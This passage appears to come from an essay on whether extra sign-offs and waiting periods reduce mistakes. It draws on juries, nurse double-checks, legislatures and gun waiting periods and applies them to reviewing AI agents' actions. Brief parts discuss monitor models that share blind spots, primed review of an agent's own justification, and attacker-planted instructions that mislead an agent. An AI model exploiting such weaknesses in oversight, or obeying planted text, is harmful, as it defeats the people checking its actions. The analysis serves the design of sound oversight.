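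By the same measure, human annotators provided 4.0 to 5.8 votes across three sets of questions, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. But Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, so some of the models' shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. Forecasts avoid this problem because they can be checked against what happened. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by three models from different companies and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Among human forecasters, the correlation is usually 0.1 to 0.3. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3% on legal questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

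Extra sign-offs can't catch a fault that every available reviewer misses, and correlations between pairs of reviewers can understate how often that happens in a large panel. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, and all 67 failed on the same 17, or 5.2%. The correlations between pairs had implied about 2%. Wrong entries in the answer key would produce the same pattern, so the true figure may be lower.

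Better models may not solve this. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones had more correlated errors, even when different companies had built them. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate reviewers let fewer bad actions through, but a second reviewer then catches a smaller share of those the first one missed.

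Gorbett and colleagues also suggest a simple check that needs no answer key, in which both reviewers are asked about a claim and, separately, about its opposite. If both reviewers accept both statements, they must share at least one mistake. For AI actions, a company could ask each reviewer whether a command is safe and, in a fresh session, whether it is dangerous. The check misses reviewers who are consistently wrong, as when both call a dangerous command safe and deny that it is dangerous.

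### Signers who allow for each other

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in a 2004 article on guarding nuclear sites that adding guards often changes how other people behave. Extra guards can shirk because they expect others to do the work, and managers who feel well protected may take more risks. An extra guard is also one more insider who could help a thief. The running example has so far assumed that adding a reviewer doesn't change how the others behave. If each of two signers relaxed and let through 45% of bad actions instead of 20%, the pair would let through 0.45 × 0.45, or about 20%, which is no better than one careful reviewer.

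Careful signers can also rationally ignore their own doubts. Suppose three people must all approve an action, 1% of actions are bad, and a bad one does 100 times as much harm as a good one does good. One of the three has doubts. Her signature matters only if the other two approve, since the action fails otherwise. If both have approved it honestly, the odds that it is good are about 251 to 1 despite her doubts, so she should sign. But if the others reason the same way, their approvals are much weaker evidence than she supposes, and three signatures might be a weaker safeguard than one.

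Sah and Stiglitz considered whether reviewers would misreport their views for strategic reasons, and concluded that reasonably competent ones wouldn't. But they left out the option of approving everything regardless of the evidence. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) applied the argument about ignoring one's doubts to juries. In the paper's model, a unanimity rule can produce high rates of both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, and a larger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent person.

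Experiments support only part of this. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) set up juries of three and six people. When conviction required a unanimous vote, many jurors voted to convict even though their own evidence pointed to innocence, as predicted. But contrary to the prediction, these juries convicted fewer innocent defendants than majority-rule juries did. People evidently adjust their votes strategically, but not consistently enough to cancel the stricter rule's protection.

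The theory's conclusions also change under more realistic assumptions. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) allows for mistrials and for jurors who talk before voting, and finds general conditions under which honest voting is rational and unanimity beats every other rule. Goeree and Yariv (2011), in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, found that discussion improved group decisions and made the choice between majority and unanimity matter much less. Mistrials are less relevant to sign-off, where a single refusal normally stops the action, but resubmitting a refused plan after revision is similar.

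Unanimity may even reduce shirking. *A rationale for unanimity in committees* argues that under majority rule a member can leave the hard decision to others, because one vote often doesn't matter, whereas under unanimity all members share responsibility equally. This is hard to reconcile with Sagan's guards unless the details matter a great deal. The difference may be that a committee member knows her vote can block the decision, while a guard can assume somebody else is watching the gate.

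Requiring the right number of approvals removes the temptation to sign despite doubts. In the three-person example, the best rule is two out of three. Under that rule, a doubtful reviewer's vote matters only when the other two disagree, and the odds that the action is good are then about 7 to 1, far short of the 100 to 1 she needs to approve it. She should therefore refuse, as her own evidence suggests. Discussion helps too, but Sah warns that it can spread one person's mistake to the others, so it seems sensible to record each reviewer's verdict before they talk.

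### Two nurses and one dose

Many hospitals require two nurses to check high-risk medicines before giving them to a patient. This is about the closest thing there is to a real test of a second sign-off. In 2020, Koyama and colleagues systematically reviewed studies of double-checking and found too little evidence to say whether it leads to fewer errors than single-checking, a conclusion that *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* repeats. Most of the studies that compared the two had not measured whether nurses checked independently. A later review, *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses to Reduce Medication Administration*, cites Koyama and colleagues as showing that double-checking is ineffective. That goes too far, because these studies cannot show whether independent checks work if nurses may not have done them.

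Some studies do find a benefit. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines with single-checking and 2.12 with double-checking. That is 29% fewer errors, or one prevented for roughly every 1,160 double checks. If a check took two minutes, preventing one error would take about 39 hours of the second nurse's time, which might be worthwhile for chemotherapy but not for paracetamol.

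A 29% cut is also far less than independent checking should achieve. A second nurse who missed a fifth of the errors that reached her would cut them by 80%. Two such nurses would achieve only 29% if their misses had a correlation of about 0.64. Carelessness, interruptions and skipped checks could produce the same number, and the study can't show which explanation is right.

Skipped checks are part of the problem. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation in which hospital staff had to spot planted hazards, participants carried out a median of one of the seven steps in the double check. Only 48% checked the dose, which was the most common step. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* reports that nurses skip checks for reasons including interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a free colleague and a belief that the check isn't needed.

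Surveys of hospital practice can't settle how well double-checking works. *Medical error in neonatal units* covers 89 Italian units that care for newborns. Units that double-checked only high-risk drugs during preparation had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors as units that double-checked all drugs. But units with no double check did not differ significantly from those that checked all drugs, though they would be expected to have more errors if double-checking prevented them. Units with more errors may have introduced targeted checks in response, or some units may be better at reporting mistakes.

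When two nurses must sign off on a dose, how the second nurse checks it probably matters more than having her signature. In an independent check, she works out the dose herself before seeing her colleague's answer. In a "primed" check, as "Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking" calls it, her colleague gives her the answer and she confirms it, so both can easily make the same mistake. A reviewer who reads an AI agent's explanation of why its command is safe before looking at the command is also doing a primed check.

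## When waiting improves a decision

A hospital could also require nurses to wait an hour before giving any high-risk dose. The hour alone would not correct a wrong dose, because a wait improves a decision only if something relevant changes in the meantime. This can happen in three main ways. New information may arrive, such as a blood test result. Someone else may examine the decision, as when a pharmacist reads the order. Or the person who made it may have slept or calmed down.

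A single contract can involve all of these. A man who joins a gym in January may have two weeks to cancel. In that time he may hear of a cheaper gym, his wife may read the small print, or his enthusiasm may wear off.

Waiting for information makes sense only if the information is on its way and could change the decision. Waiting for someone to examine the decision helps only if that person has time to look for problems and the power to stop it. Cooling off needs no outsider, but it works only on someone whose judgement was temporarily poor. The right length of delay also varies, because anger usually passes within hours or days, while a scientific dispute can last for decades. Allensworth argues in *Delay and Its Benefits for Judicial Rulemaking Under Scientific Uncertainty* that the US Supreme Court sometimes declines to change a rule when new scientific arguments first appear and later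 changes it because of the same arguments. By then other scientists have presumably had time to test them.

### Waiting rules in legislatures

In *Timing Rules and Legal Institutions*, the legal scholars Gersen and Posner (2007) point out that restrictions on when legislatures may act are everywhere, but that lawyers had paid them little attention. They think such rules should reduce agency problems, which arise when people who act on behalf of others serve themselves instead. They think the rules should also mitigate "deliberative pathologies", the ways in which a group's reasoning goes wrong. Panic after a disaster is probably the most familiar example.

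Members of the US Congress set their own pay, which creates an agency problem. Under the Twenty-Seventh Amendment, a change in pay takes effect only after the next House election, so voters can remove members who voted for a raise before they collect it. The rule is narrow. The Congressional Research Service (2023) describes a case in which three House members, fined for refusing to wear masks during the pandemic, argued that deducting the fines from their salaries violated the amendment. A judge dismissed the complaint because the fines did not change their annual salaries as set by law. Every waiting rule needs a similar limit on what it covers, and actions outside that limit take effect immediately.

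New York's constitution gives legislators time to read a bill by requiring it to be on their desks in its final form at least three legislative days before the final vote (quoted in Bopst and Galie, 2013, *It Ain't Necessarily So*). It also bans amendments at the last reading, so members cannot spend three days studying one text and then vote on another.

Thomas Jefferson wanted a much longer wait. In a letter to James Madison, he suggested that legislators wait twelve months after finishing a bill, then vote on it "without changing a word" (quoted in Blackman, 2013, *I agree with Jefferson on Waiting Period for Laws*). Two thirds of both houses could agree to go faster.

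Any such rule needs an exception for emergencies, and its strength depends on who can use that exception. New York's governor can waive the three-day wait by certifying facts that call for an immediate vote, but a governor who wants the bill passed is not a neutral judge of its urgency. Jefferson's exception would require a two-thirds vote, which would usually have to include some of the bill's opponents. Blackman, a law professor, prefers a later check, in which a law passed in a hurry would need a supermajority to stay in force.

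Delay rules also have drawbacks. Gersen and Posner stress that a law's timing decides who gains and who loses, so delaying a good law withholds benefits from the people it would help and gives those who profit from the old law more time to do so. People may also take less care if they know a wait will follow. Niblett (2017), in *Delaying declarations of constitutional invalidity*, studies courts that strike down a law but leave it in force for a while so that the government can replace it. This avoids disruption and wasted investment, but it also gives governments less reason to make their laws constitutional in the first place.

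Postponing a law's effects can even make the decision itself worse. If legislators enjoy the benefits now and leave the costs for later, as when they finance spending with debt, the result is "a recipe for inefficient legislation" (Fagan and Levmore, 2017). But postponement can also make a decision fairer. Suppose two parties agree to create federal judgeships that the winner of the next presidential election will fill. Neither party knows which of them will benefit, so both have reason to ask how many judges the courts need. The delay improves the decision when they vote, even if nothing happens during the wait.

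### The House of Lords and the Swedish parliament

Constitutions often slow down changes to themselves. Albert (2019), in *Temporal Limitations in Constitutional Amendment*, notes that many democratic constitutions set time requirements for proposing an amendment, ratifying it, or both. Britain and Sweden build long waits into lawmaking in quite different ways, although Britain's applies mostly to ordinary laws.

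Until 1911 the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the British parliament, could veto any bill. The Parliament Act of that year replaced most of this veto with a power to delay. If the Lords rejected a bill, the elected House of Commons could still make it law by passing it in three successive sessions, with at least two years between the bill's first main debate in the Commons and its last passage there. The Parliament Act of 1949 cut this to two sessions and one year. For bills that deal only with taxes and spending, the delay is one month. The Lords kept a full veto over any bill to extend the life of a parliament beyond five years, since a government could otherwise use its majority to postpone an election it expected to lose.

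Only bills that the Lords object to have to wait the year, and those are the bills where a second look is most likely to be useful. From 1911 to 2004 only seven bills became law without the Lords' consent, among them the 1949 Act and a ban on hunting with dogs. Governments usually seem to have preferred a compromise to a year's wait. But the Lords' power to delay is much stronger near the end of a parliament. A government with four years left can wait out the delay, while one with eight months left loses its bill unless it wins the election and starts again. This is how a chamber without a veto could kill bills, which Tsebelis admitted his theory couldn't explain.

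To amend Sweden's constitution, its parliament, the Riksdag, must pass the same text twice, with a general election in between. The proposal must normally reach the chamber at least nine months before the election. A simple majority has been enough in both votes. The wait is a safeguard because a newly elected parliament casts the second vote, and it may have a different majority and has no need to defend the first vote.

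Voters may not examine the amendment closely during the election. They choose a party for many reasons, and a technical amendment may not come up in the campaign. If the main parties agree on the amendment and expect to keep their seats, the second vote could be a formality. The rule is probably most effective against a government with a narrow majority that wants to change the constitution in its own favour, because that government has to risk losing its majority before the second vote.

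### The value of keeping options open

Waiting can be worthwhile even when nobody doubts the original reasoning. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that an irreversible choice has a hidden drawback, because it gives up the chance to use what people learn later. Arrow and Fisher were thinking of unspoilt land that a developer might build on.

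Suppose a broadcaster can wipe a collection of old tapes and save $100,000 a year in storage for two years. There is a 30% chance that a streaming service will offer $500,000 for the programmes in the second year, and the broadcaster will know at the start of that year whether it will. The figures are invented. The table compares each result with keeping the tapes for both years.

| Choice | Offer comes (30%) | No offer (70%) | Average |
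|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe now | −$300,000 | +$200,000 | +$50,000 |
| Keep for both years | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Wait a year, then decide | $0 | +$100,000 | +$70,000 |

A manager who compares wiping the tapes with keeping them will wipe them, because wiping is worth $50,000 on average. But waiting a year to decide is worth $70,000, even after $100,000 in storage costs, because the broadcaster never wipes tapes it could have sold.

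The option to wait is valuable only when the action is hard to undo and the decision maker could learn something useful in the meantime. If the broadcaster could learn nothing before the second year's decision, waiting would only cost money, and it should wipe the tapes now. It should also wipe them now if a collector had copies and would sell them back for $20,000, because the mistake would then be cheap to correct.

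Parisi, Fon and Ghei (2001), in *The Value of Waiting in Lawmaking*, apply the same reasoning to legislation. A legislature can't recover the effort of making a law that turns out badly, is often unsure what the law will achieve, and can usually postpone the decision. As its title suggests, *Optimal Timing of Legal Intervention* (Luppi and Parisi, 2009), a response to Gersen and Posner, treats timing rules as part of finding the best moment to act. According to Fagan and Khan, in *Optimal Legal Moments and Stabilization Rules*, a later version of Parisi's model favours delay when lawmaking costs can't be recovered, when the situation is becoming clearer, when the law will be worth more later, and when its immediate benefits are small.

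Sometimes, though, people learn by acting. Parisi and colleagues extend their model to laws whose effects become known only once they are in force. In that case, waiting delays both the evidence and the benefits. A regulator in this position may do better to allow something and keep the power to stop it. An article from Bocconi University gives the example of an oil project that a government approves but can later shut down. The article also describes how companies can undermine this approach by deliberately making reversal more expensive. For instance, two firms that expect a regulator to reconsider their merger can quickly combine their computer platforms. When firms can do this, the regulator has a stronger case for blocking the merger beforehand.

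Waiting is also dangerous when the harm may arrive first. In Fagan and Khan's model, lawmakers decide when a preventive law should take effect, knowing that a crisis may come sooner. If a government starts on a sea wall too soon, it may build in the wrong place or find that the town didn't need a wall. If it sets a distant date, the flood may come first. A distant date also leads residents to prepare less, because precautions such as house repairs work well alongside a wall but do little good without one. The best date is therefore earlier than it would be if people took the same precautions whatever the date.

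### How long to wait

A simple model illustrates how these considerations determine the length of a wait. Its numbers are invented, and it leaves out a good deal.

Suppose a share a of pending actions are bad, and each bad one causes a loss L if it takes effect. While an action waits, someone may find the fault and cancel it. The detection rate d is the chance per hour of this happening, and it stays constant, so the chance that a fault is still undiscovered after T hours is e^(−dT). Each hour of waiting costs c. The expected cost of a wait of T hours is then

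a·L·e^(−dT) + c·T.

A little more waiting reduces the expected loss at a rate of a·L·d·e^(−dT) per hour and costs c per hour. It pays to keep waiting until the two are equal, which gives

T = ln(aLd / c) / d.

If aLd is no larger than c, even the first minute costs more than it saves, and the best wait is zero.

For example, if 1% of actions are bad and each bad action loses $1,000,000, the expected cost per action with no wait is $10,000. Waiting costs $500 an hour, and the detection rate is 0.5 per hour, so reviewers take two hours on average to find a fault. Since aLd is $5,000, ten times the hourly cost of waiting, the best wait is ln(10) / 0.5, or about 4.6 hours. By then reviewers have caught 90% of the bad actions, and the expected cost per action is about $3,300, including $2,300 for waiting.

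The best wait grows slowly as the possible loss increases. A loss ten times as large would only double the wait, to 9.2 hours, and a loss a tenth as large would reduce it to zero.

| Detection rate per hour | Best wait | Expected cost per action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | None | $10,000 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 hours | $8,470 |
| 0.5 | 4.6 hours | $3,300 |
| 5 | 55 minutes | $560 |

As detection gets worse, the best wait gets longer, but only up to a point. With these figures it peaks at about 7.4 hours, when the detection rate is near 0.14, and falls to zero below 0.05. If nobody looks and no news can arrive, d is zero and waiting only adds to the loss. The table also suggests that money is well spent on better detection. At a detection rate of 0.1, the best wait reduces the expected loss by only 15%, while raising the rate to 0.5 reduces it much more and shortens the best wait.

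The least realistic assumption is that reviewers find faults at a constant rate. Reviewers go home, and a 4.6-hour wait that starts at six in the evening costs $2,300 without anyone finding a fault. A company should therefore count only the hours when someone is reviewing. Some faults also escape every available reviewer, as in Chen's test. If half the faults were of this kind, the best wait would fall to 3.2 hours, and those faults would get through however long the company waited.

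The cost of waiting isn't constant either. Delaying a payment may cost nothing for three days and then incur a penalty on the fourth. Delaying a repair to software under attack could cost far more than $500 an hour, and at $5,000 an hour the best wait in the example is zero.

### Handguns and cooling off

The detection rate can be above zero without a reviewer if the decider changes her own mind. The best-known evidence comes from American laws that make people wait, typically two to seven days, between buying a handgun and receiving it. Governments have also imposed waits on medical procedures and other high-stakes decisions (Grossmann 2025, *Paternalism and Deliberation*). The usual argument for these waits is that people choose differently in a "hot" state, such as rage, than in a "cool" one.

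*Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) covers every change in handgun waiting-period laws from 1970 to 2014. It compares changes in gun deaths in states that adopted a waiting period with changes in other states over the same years. Waiting periods were associated with about 17% fewer gun homicides, or 36 fewer a year in an average state. Killings by other means did not rise significantly, so would-be killers apparently didn't switch weapons. The authors estimate that the 17 jurisdictions with waiting periods in 2014 avoided about 750 gun homicides a year, and that extending the policy to the rest of the country would prevent another 910 a year.

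States choose their own laws, often for reasons connected with crime, so the study also examined a change that Congress imposed. From February 1994 to November 1998, the Brady Act required background checks on people who bought handguns from dealers, with a five-day wait to carry them out. This created a waiting period in 19 states that had none, and the estimate was again 17%.

The agreement is encouraging, but the figure is less certain than it looks. The standard errors for the full period imply a range of roughly 5% to 28%. Allowing each state its own long-term trend lowers the estimate to about 12%. If the calculation ignores background checks, the Brady estimate drops to 10% and is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An earlier study of the Brady Act, by Jens Ludwig and Philip Cook, found no clear effect on homicides. Luca and colleagues classified 16 states differently and gave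 reasons for each, and their classification looks more careful.

The results for suicide are weaker, which is surprising because suicide seems the clearest case of an impulse that may pass. The main estimates show 7% to 11% fewer gun suicides. With separate state trends and the full set of controls, the reduction shrinks to about 1% and could easily be chance, and suicides by other means appear to rise.

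The evidence also doesn't quite settle whether the delay worked without a reviewer. Luca and colleagues estimated the effects of waits and background checks separately, and found a clear effect only for waits. But the estimate for checks is so imprecise that checks could have cut gun homicides by nearly as much as waits. The Brady Act's five days also gave local police time to investigate the buyer, and the analysis treats an instant check and a five-day one as the same. Some of the apparent effect of cooling off may therefore come from better checking. Still, delay alone probably prevents some killings.

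A delay in buying a gun could prevent a shooting in several ways. The buyer's anger may fade. He may also lose his opportunity, for instance because the person he meant to shoot has left town. And someone who wants a gun only for tonight may not bother to order one that arrives next week.

Little of this carries over to an AI system. A language model does not calm down during a pause. In most systems its internal settings stay fixed during use, so the same text an hour later will produce the same range of answers. The nearest thing to a hot state is probably a long session in which the agent has picked up a false assumption, or an instruction that an attacker planted in a document. In a fresh session without that text, the agent may well judge the action differently, much as Claude found some of its own errors in fresh sessions in Song's test. The improvement comes from removing the text,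 which takes seconds, rather than from waiting.

A delay gives the people who instruct an AI agent time to cool off. A business owner who tells an agent at midnight to email the whole staff about a colleague's failings might cancel the message at breakfast, and an overnight hold would let her. A delay can also outlast an attacker's opportunity. Suppose a thief with a stolen password orders an agent to transfer money, and the owner changes the password before morning. An overnight hold stops the theft only if the system checks again, at the time of payment, that the order is still authorized.

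## What legislative records show about haste and error

Parliaments keep dated records of thousands of decisions, so they are one of the few places where researchers can check whether slower decisions contain fewer mistakes. But no parliament lists the laws it got wrong, so researchers count things that tend to accompany mistakes, such as corrected documents, clumsy drafting, and amendments soon after a law passes.

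Some legislative mistakes are obvious. In 2011 Indiana's legislature accidentally repealed the state's social services agency, and the governor had to order it to keep operating until lawmakers could fix the law the following year (The Indiana Lawyer, *In mad dash by state lawmakers, errors can happen*). A 2013 bill would have funded the entire US government with $967 million instead of $967 billion (Lewallen, 2017, *Why Congressional Republicans may come to regret moving so quickly*). Most drafting errors are much harder to spot, and some are discovered only when people disagree in court about what a law means.

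### Corrected reports in the US Senate

Before the US Senate debates a bill, a committee often publishes a report explaining it. If the report contains a mistake, the Senate can issue a "star print", a corrected edition with a small black star on its title page. In *Legislative Error and the “Politics of Haste”* (2016), the political scientist Jonathan Lewallen used these corrections to study errors from 1981 to 2012. Errors were more common when one party controlled both the House and the Senate, when the Senate majority had just changed hands, and when a committee had inexperienced members or a heavy workload.

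Errors also rose when Congress cut funding for the Senate's Legislative Counsel, which drafts legal text for senators. Lewallen estimates that one-party control raises the odds of an error by about 10%, which is a small effect. If 5% of reports needed correcting under divided control, about 5.5% would need it under one-party control.

Star prints count only the errors that somebody caught, so a committee that reads its reports carefully may issue more corrections than a careless one. Better-funded drafters should catch more errors, yet corrections fell as funding rose, which suggests that star prints at least partly reflect real mistakes. But all the corrected reports came from the Senate, and the House surely makes mistakes too, so the count also depends on each chamber's habits. The errors they correct are also in committee reports, which are not themselves laws.

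Lewallen explains the effect of one-party control with what the political scientist David Mayhew calls the "politics of haste". A party that controls Congress tries to pass as much as it can before the next election, and takes less care. In an interview with VICE, Lewallen also says that more people look over a bill when the process is bipartisan. The first explanation implies that the majority needs more time, and the second that it needs readers from the other party. Star prints can't be used to tell the two explanations apart, because one-party control changes both the time pressure and the other party's involvement.

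Bills tend to become law faster under one-party control. Hughes and Carlson (2015), in *How party polarization makes the legislative process even slower*, studied more than 2,200 important US bills from 1949 to 2010. Under divided government, when the president's party lacked a majority in at least one chamber, bills took about 60 days longer on average to become law. The difference appeared only when the two parties were moderately or very far apart in ideology, as veto player theory predicts. But Hughes and Carlson did not measure errors, and the parties may well have spent the extra time bargaining instead of checking the text.

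The Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health care law, took 187 days to become law, while Democrats controlled the presidency and both chambers of Congress. Yet a congressional staffer later blamed a "rushed" process for its most famous flaw. The law offered subsidies to people who bought insurance through an exchange "established by the State", but in many states the federal government ran the exchange. Opponents argued in court that people in those states could get no subsidy, and the Supreme Court ruled for the government in 2015. Legislators can change a bill until its last days, so the time it takes to pass is a poor guide to how long anyone had to read the final version.

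### Hungary's faster parliament

Lawmaking sped up much more sharply in Hungary. Viktor Orbán's party won a two-thirds majority in 2010, and parliament began to pass about 19 laws a month, more than under any government since 1990. In *A magyar törvényhozás minősége 1998-2012* (2014), a report on the quality of Hungarian law-making, Corruption Research Center Budapest measured the time from a bill's introduction to its publication as law. The average was 41 days in 2010–2012, compared with 56 to 84 days under the governments of the previous twelve years. The median also fell, from between 44 and 63.5 days to 34, so a few extremely fast laws can't explain the drop.

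The researchers then counted how many laws parliament amended within a year of publishing them.

| When Hungary published the laws | Laws | Amended within a year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2006 | 81 | 8 | 9.9% |
| 2007 | 184 | 8 | 4.3% |
| 2008 | 114 | 9 | 7.9% |
| 2009 | 163 | 15 | 9.2% |
| Early 2010 | 41 | 7 | 17.1% |
| Late 2010 (new government) | 150 | 17 | 11.3% |
| 2011 | 211 | 55 | 26.1% |

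Before the change of government, parliament amended 47 of 583 laws within a year, or about 8%. In 2011 the share was more than three times as high. The report attributes the increase to a combination of more laws, less time for each, and more bills from individual members of parliament, which can skip the consultation that ministries must carry out. It describes its results as preliminary, and it compares the periods without adjusting for other differences between them.

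Another possible explanation is that the government's large majority caused both the speed and the amendments, so slower passage would have made little difference. A government with two thirds of the seats can amend any law in a few weeks, so it may change laws that a weaker government would have left alone. Orbán's government was also replacing the constitution at the time, which meant changing many other laws. International IDEA, in *Parliamentary rules democratic backsliding and resilient design*, reports that Hungary, Poland and El Salvador all came to rely far more on fast-track procedures as their governments escaped normal scrutiny. Such governments may see quick amendment as an ordinary way to govern.

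The figures for late 2010 don't fit either explanation very well. The same party had the same majority and a full year to amend those laws, but it amended only 11.3% of them. If a dominant majority were enough to produce frequent amendment, that share should have been higher. The same is probably true of speed, although the report does not give the average time for those months separately. Something particular to the laws of 2011, perhaps the new constitution, seems to have mattered as well.

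Comparing individual laws also gives the haste explanation little support. Hungarian political scientists built a legislative stability index for the laws of 1990 to 2014. For each law, it counts the passages that parliament changed before the next election. Laws that passed quickly did not score significantly worse than laws that passed slowly. Long laws scored worse, and laws that needed a two-thirds majority scored better, which makes sense because they are harder to amend. But the analysis left out every law that parliament never amended in that time, so it could not test whether hurried laws were more likely to be amended, only whether they needed more changes when they were.

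### Impact assessments and time in parliament

In *Can impact assessments tame legislative drift?*, the most detailed comparison of individual laws, Brenner and Fazekas (2021) studied more than 2,500 laws that France, Hungary, Italy and the United Kingdom passed from 2006 to 2012. They asked whether laws last longer if the government first publishes an impact assessment, a study of whom a proposed law would affect and what it would cost them. They compared the monthly rate at which parliaments amended laws for the first time, counting only laws not yet amended. This allows a fair comparison between a law from 2006 and one from 2011, which had far less time to be amended.

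Laws with an assessment were amended for the first time at a rate 32% to 42% lower than laws without one, depending on which other factors the analysis accounted for. In the main estimates, doubling the number of days a bill spent in parliament was associated with a rate of first amendment about 7% higher, though this could easily be chance.

That looks odd if delay gives people time to find mistakes. The most likely reason is that parliaments spend longest on the bills they disagree about. A minor treaty may pass in three weeks without a speech against it, while a pension reform takes a year and leaves half the chamber determined to undo it. The pension reform would attract more amendments even if the extra months had improved it. Brenner and Fazekas accounted for a law's length, the government's share of seats and other political conditions, but they did not directly measure how controversial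 each bill was. The 7% figure therefore can't show that delay does harm, and it could hide a modest benefit.

The averages also hide large differences between countries. In the table below, 1 means no difference in the rate of first amendment, 0.5 means half the rate and 2 means double. The last column converts the published estimates into the effect of doubling a bill's time in parliament.

| Country | With an impact assessment | With twice as long in parliament |
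|---|---|---|
| France | 0.50 | 0.96 (could be chance) |
| Hungary | 4.40 | 1.59 |
| Italy | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| United Kingdom | 1.30 (could be chance) | 0.97 (could be chance) |

Assessments and longer deliberation were both associated with more durable laws in Italy and less durable laws in Hungary. The Hungarian result for assessments is based on only 31 assessed laws out of 1,140, and the government may have chosen those laws because they were far-reaching or controversial. But the Hungarian result for time is based on all the laws, and it is hard to reconcile with the Budapest centre's view that haste caused the amendments of 2011. Mihály Fazekas worked on both studies, which cover overlapping years. Parliament amended laws more after it sped up, but the laws it amended most were those that had taken longest to pass. Controversy could explain why slower laws were amended more, even if haste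 contributed to the overall rise in amendments.

The British result also casts doubt on the idea that assessments catch errors. Brenner and Fazekas found no clear benefit in the United Kingdom, even though it has one of the most comprehensive assessment systems in the world and used it for almost half of its laws.

They suggest that assessments may work politically, by making a law look technical and impartial so that the next government finds it harder to justify changing it. Their figures partly support this. In one analysis of repeated amendments, the amendment rate for assessed laws was only 5% lower than for other laws while the same side of politics stayed in power, a difference that could be chance. After power moved between left and right, it was about 47% lower. If assessments worked by catching mistakes in the text, they should have helped under either government. But another version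 of the analysis, which looks at changes in the governing party's share of seats, finds a benefit even when that share didn't change, so the evidence is mixed.

Governments also choose which laws to assess. They often exempt emergency measures, which a later parliament would probably have to revise anyway, and this makes assessments look more effective than they are. They exempt minor laws too, which has the opposite effect. Brenner and Fazekas say they found associations and can't claim that assessments cause laws to last.

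Even so, the contrast between assessment and time fits the earlier argument that waiting helps only if someone uses the wait. An impact assessment requires someone to examine the proposal and write down what it would do. During an extra month in parliament, legislators may read the bill carefully, or it may just wait behind the budget. This evidence favours an assessment over an extra month, but only slightly, because results differ between countries.

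### Italy's growing pile of laws

Gratton, Guiso and colleagues (2021) argue in *From Weber to Kafka* that politicians who expect a short time in office have more reason to pass bad laws. A new law makes a politician look capable straight away, while voters need years to find out whether it works. A politician who passes a useless reform may well be found out before an election five years away, but probably not before one two years away. Passing many laws also overloads the civil service, so voters need even longer to judge each reform, which makes it even safer for politicians to propose bad ones.

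Italian politics became much less stable around the end of the Cold War. Gratton and colleagues analysed 75,865 laws from 1948 to 2016 and found that parliament's output rose from 261,000 words a quarter to 475,000. The writing also got worse by the standards of drafting manuals. Sentences grew about a fifth longer, references to other laws nearly doubled, and the gerund, which makes Italian legal prose harder to follow, became four times as common. Germany also experienced the end of the Cold War and the new European market rules, but its politics stayed stable and its laws showed no comparable break.

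These are measures of style, and a badly written law can still be correct. Some of the change may also come from a shift in the kind of law. The share of ordinary laws fell from 86% to 46% as governments turned to decrees, which in Italy conventionally open with a long list of earlier laws. Two of the study's four signs of poor drafting are such a preamble and the number of references to other laws. The preamble can't explain the longer sentences throughout the text, but it may make the overall decline look steeper than it was.

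Better evidence for the argument comes from individual members of parliament. Three of the Italian parliaments in the later period ended after about two years, and members could usually foresee this from the government's thin majority. Gratton and colleagues classed members as less competent if they had earned less than expected for their age and background. In the short parliaments, these members introduced 18% more bills and passed 30% more laws, relative to their colleagues, than in the full-length ones. Earnings are a crude measure of competence, since a good teacher earns less than a mediocre lawyer. But the comparison controls for anything that affected all members of a parliament equally, which most of the other studies can't do.

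Lewallen found more errors in the United States when a single party was in control, whereas Italian drafting deteriorated when coalitions were weak and divided. More vetoes evidently don't guarantee better drafting. Under both American one-party government and the short Italian parliaments, politicians were in a hurry to pass things before an election, and drafters perhaps had too much to do. Adding a veto without adding staff or time would leave both problems in place.

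### Skipping the committee in New Zealand

New Zealand's parliament has only one chamber, so its select committees do most of the review of each bill. A committee usually has six months to take public comments and propose corrections. Under a procedure called urgency, a simple majority can remove the waiting periods between a bill's stages and skip the committee. Parliament can then pass a law in a single sitting.

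*‘Urgent’ Legislation in the New Zealand House of Representatives* (McLeay, Geiringer and Higbee, 2012) compiled every use of urgency from 1987 to 2010. The share of bills affected ranged from 21% in the 1993–1996 parliament to 72% in the 1987–1990 parliament. Parliament skipped the committee stage 88 times. Transparency International New Zealand’s *Time to Raise the Bar* reported that urgency had affected over 57% of bills in the parliament elected in 2023. Many of these uses are harmless, since urgency can mean no more than sitting late to finish one stage of a bill.

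The researchers examined the 55 bills that skipped committee between 1996 and 2010. They identified a reason for 19 of them, such as an external deadline or the need to stop people from profiting before a tax change took effect. Another nine were tax measures, which New Zealand traditionally handles quickly. They found no such reason for the remaining 27, which included changes to employment law, school standards and bail. Opposition parties voted against most of these 27, so bills often skipped committee when they most needed scrutiny.

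Several of the 19 bills with a good reason for haste were corrections. One corrected an omission in the Immigration Act of 2009, and another dealt with mistakes over constables' oaths. Parliament acted quickly to end errors that six months in committee would have prolonged. A rule against haste therefore needs an exception for corrections, preferably one that covers only the correction, so that a government can't attach a new policy to it.

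McLeay and colleagues' interviewees said that parliament had often had to amend urgent laws later. The researchers did not count these amendments or compare them with amendments to ordinary laws, and they say they can't tell whether urgency usually makes laws worse. They object to urgency mainly on democratic grounds, because skipping the committee denies the public a hearing even if the law turns out well. That is a good reason to restrict urgency, but it is a different reason from preventing errors.

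### Is an early amendment a mistake?

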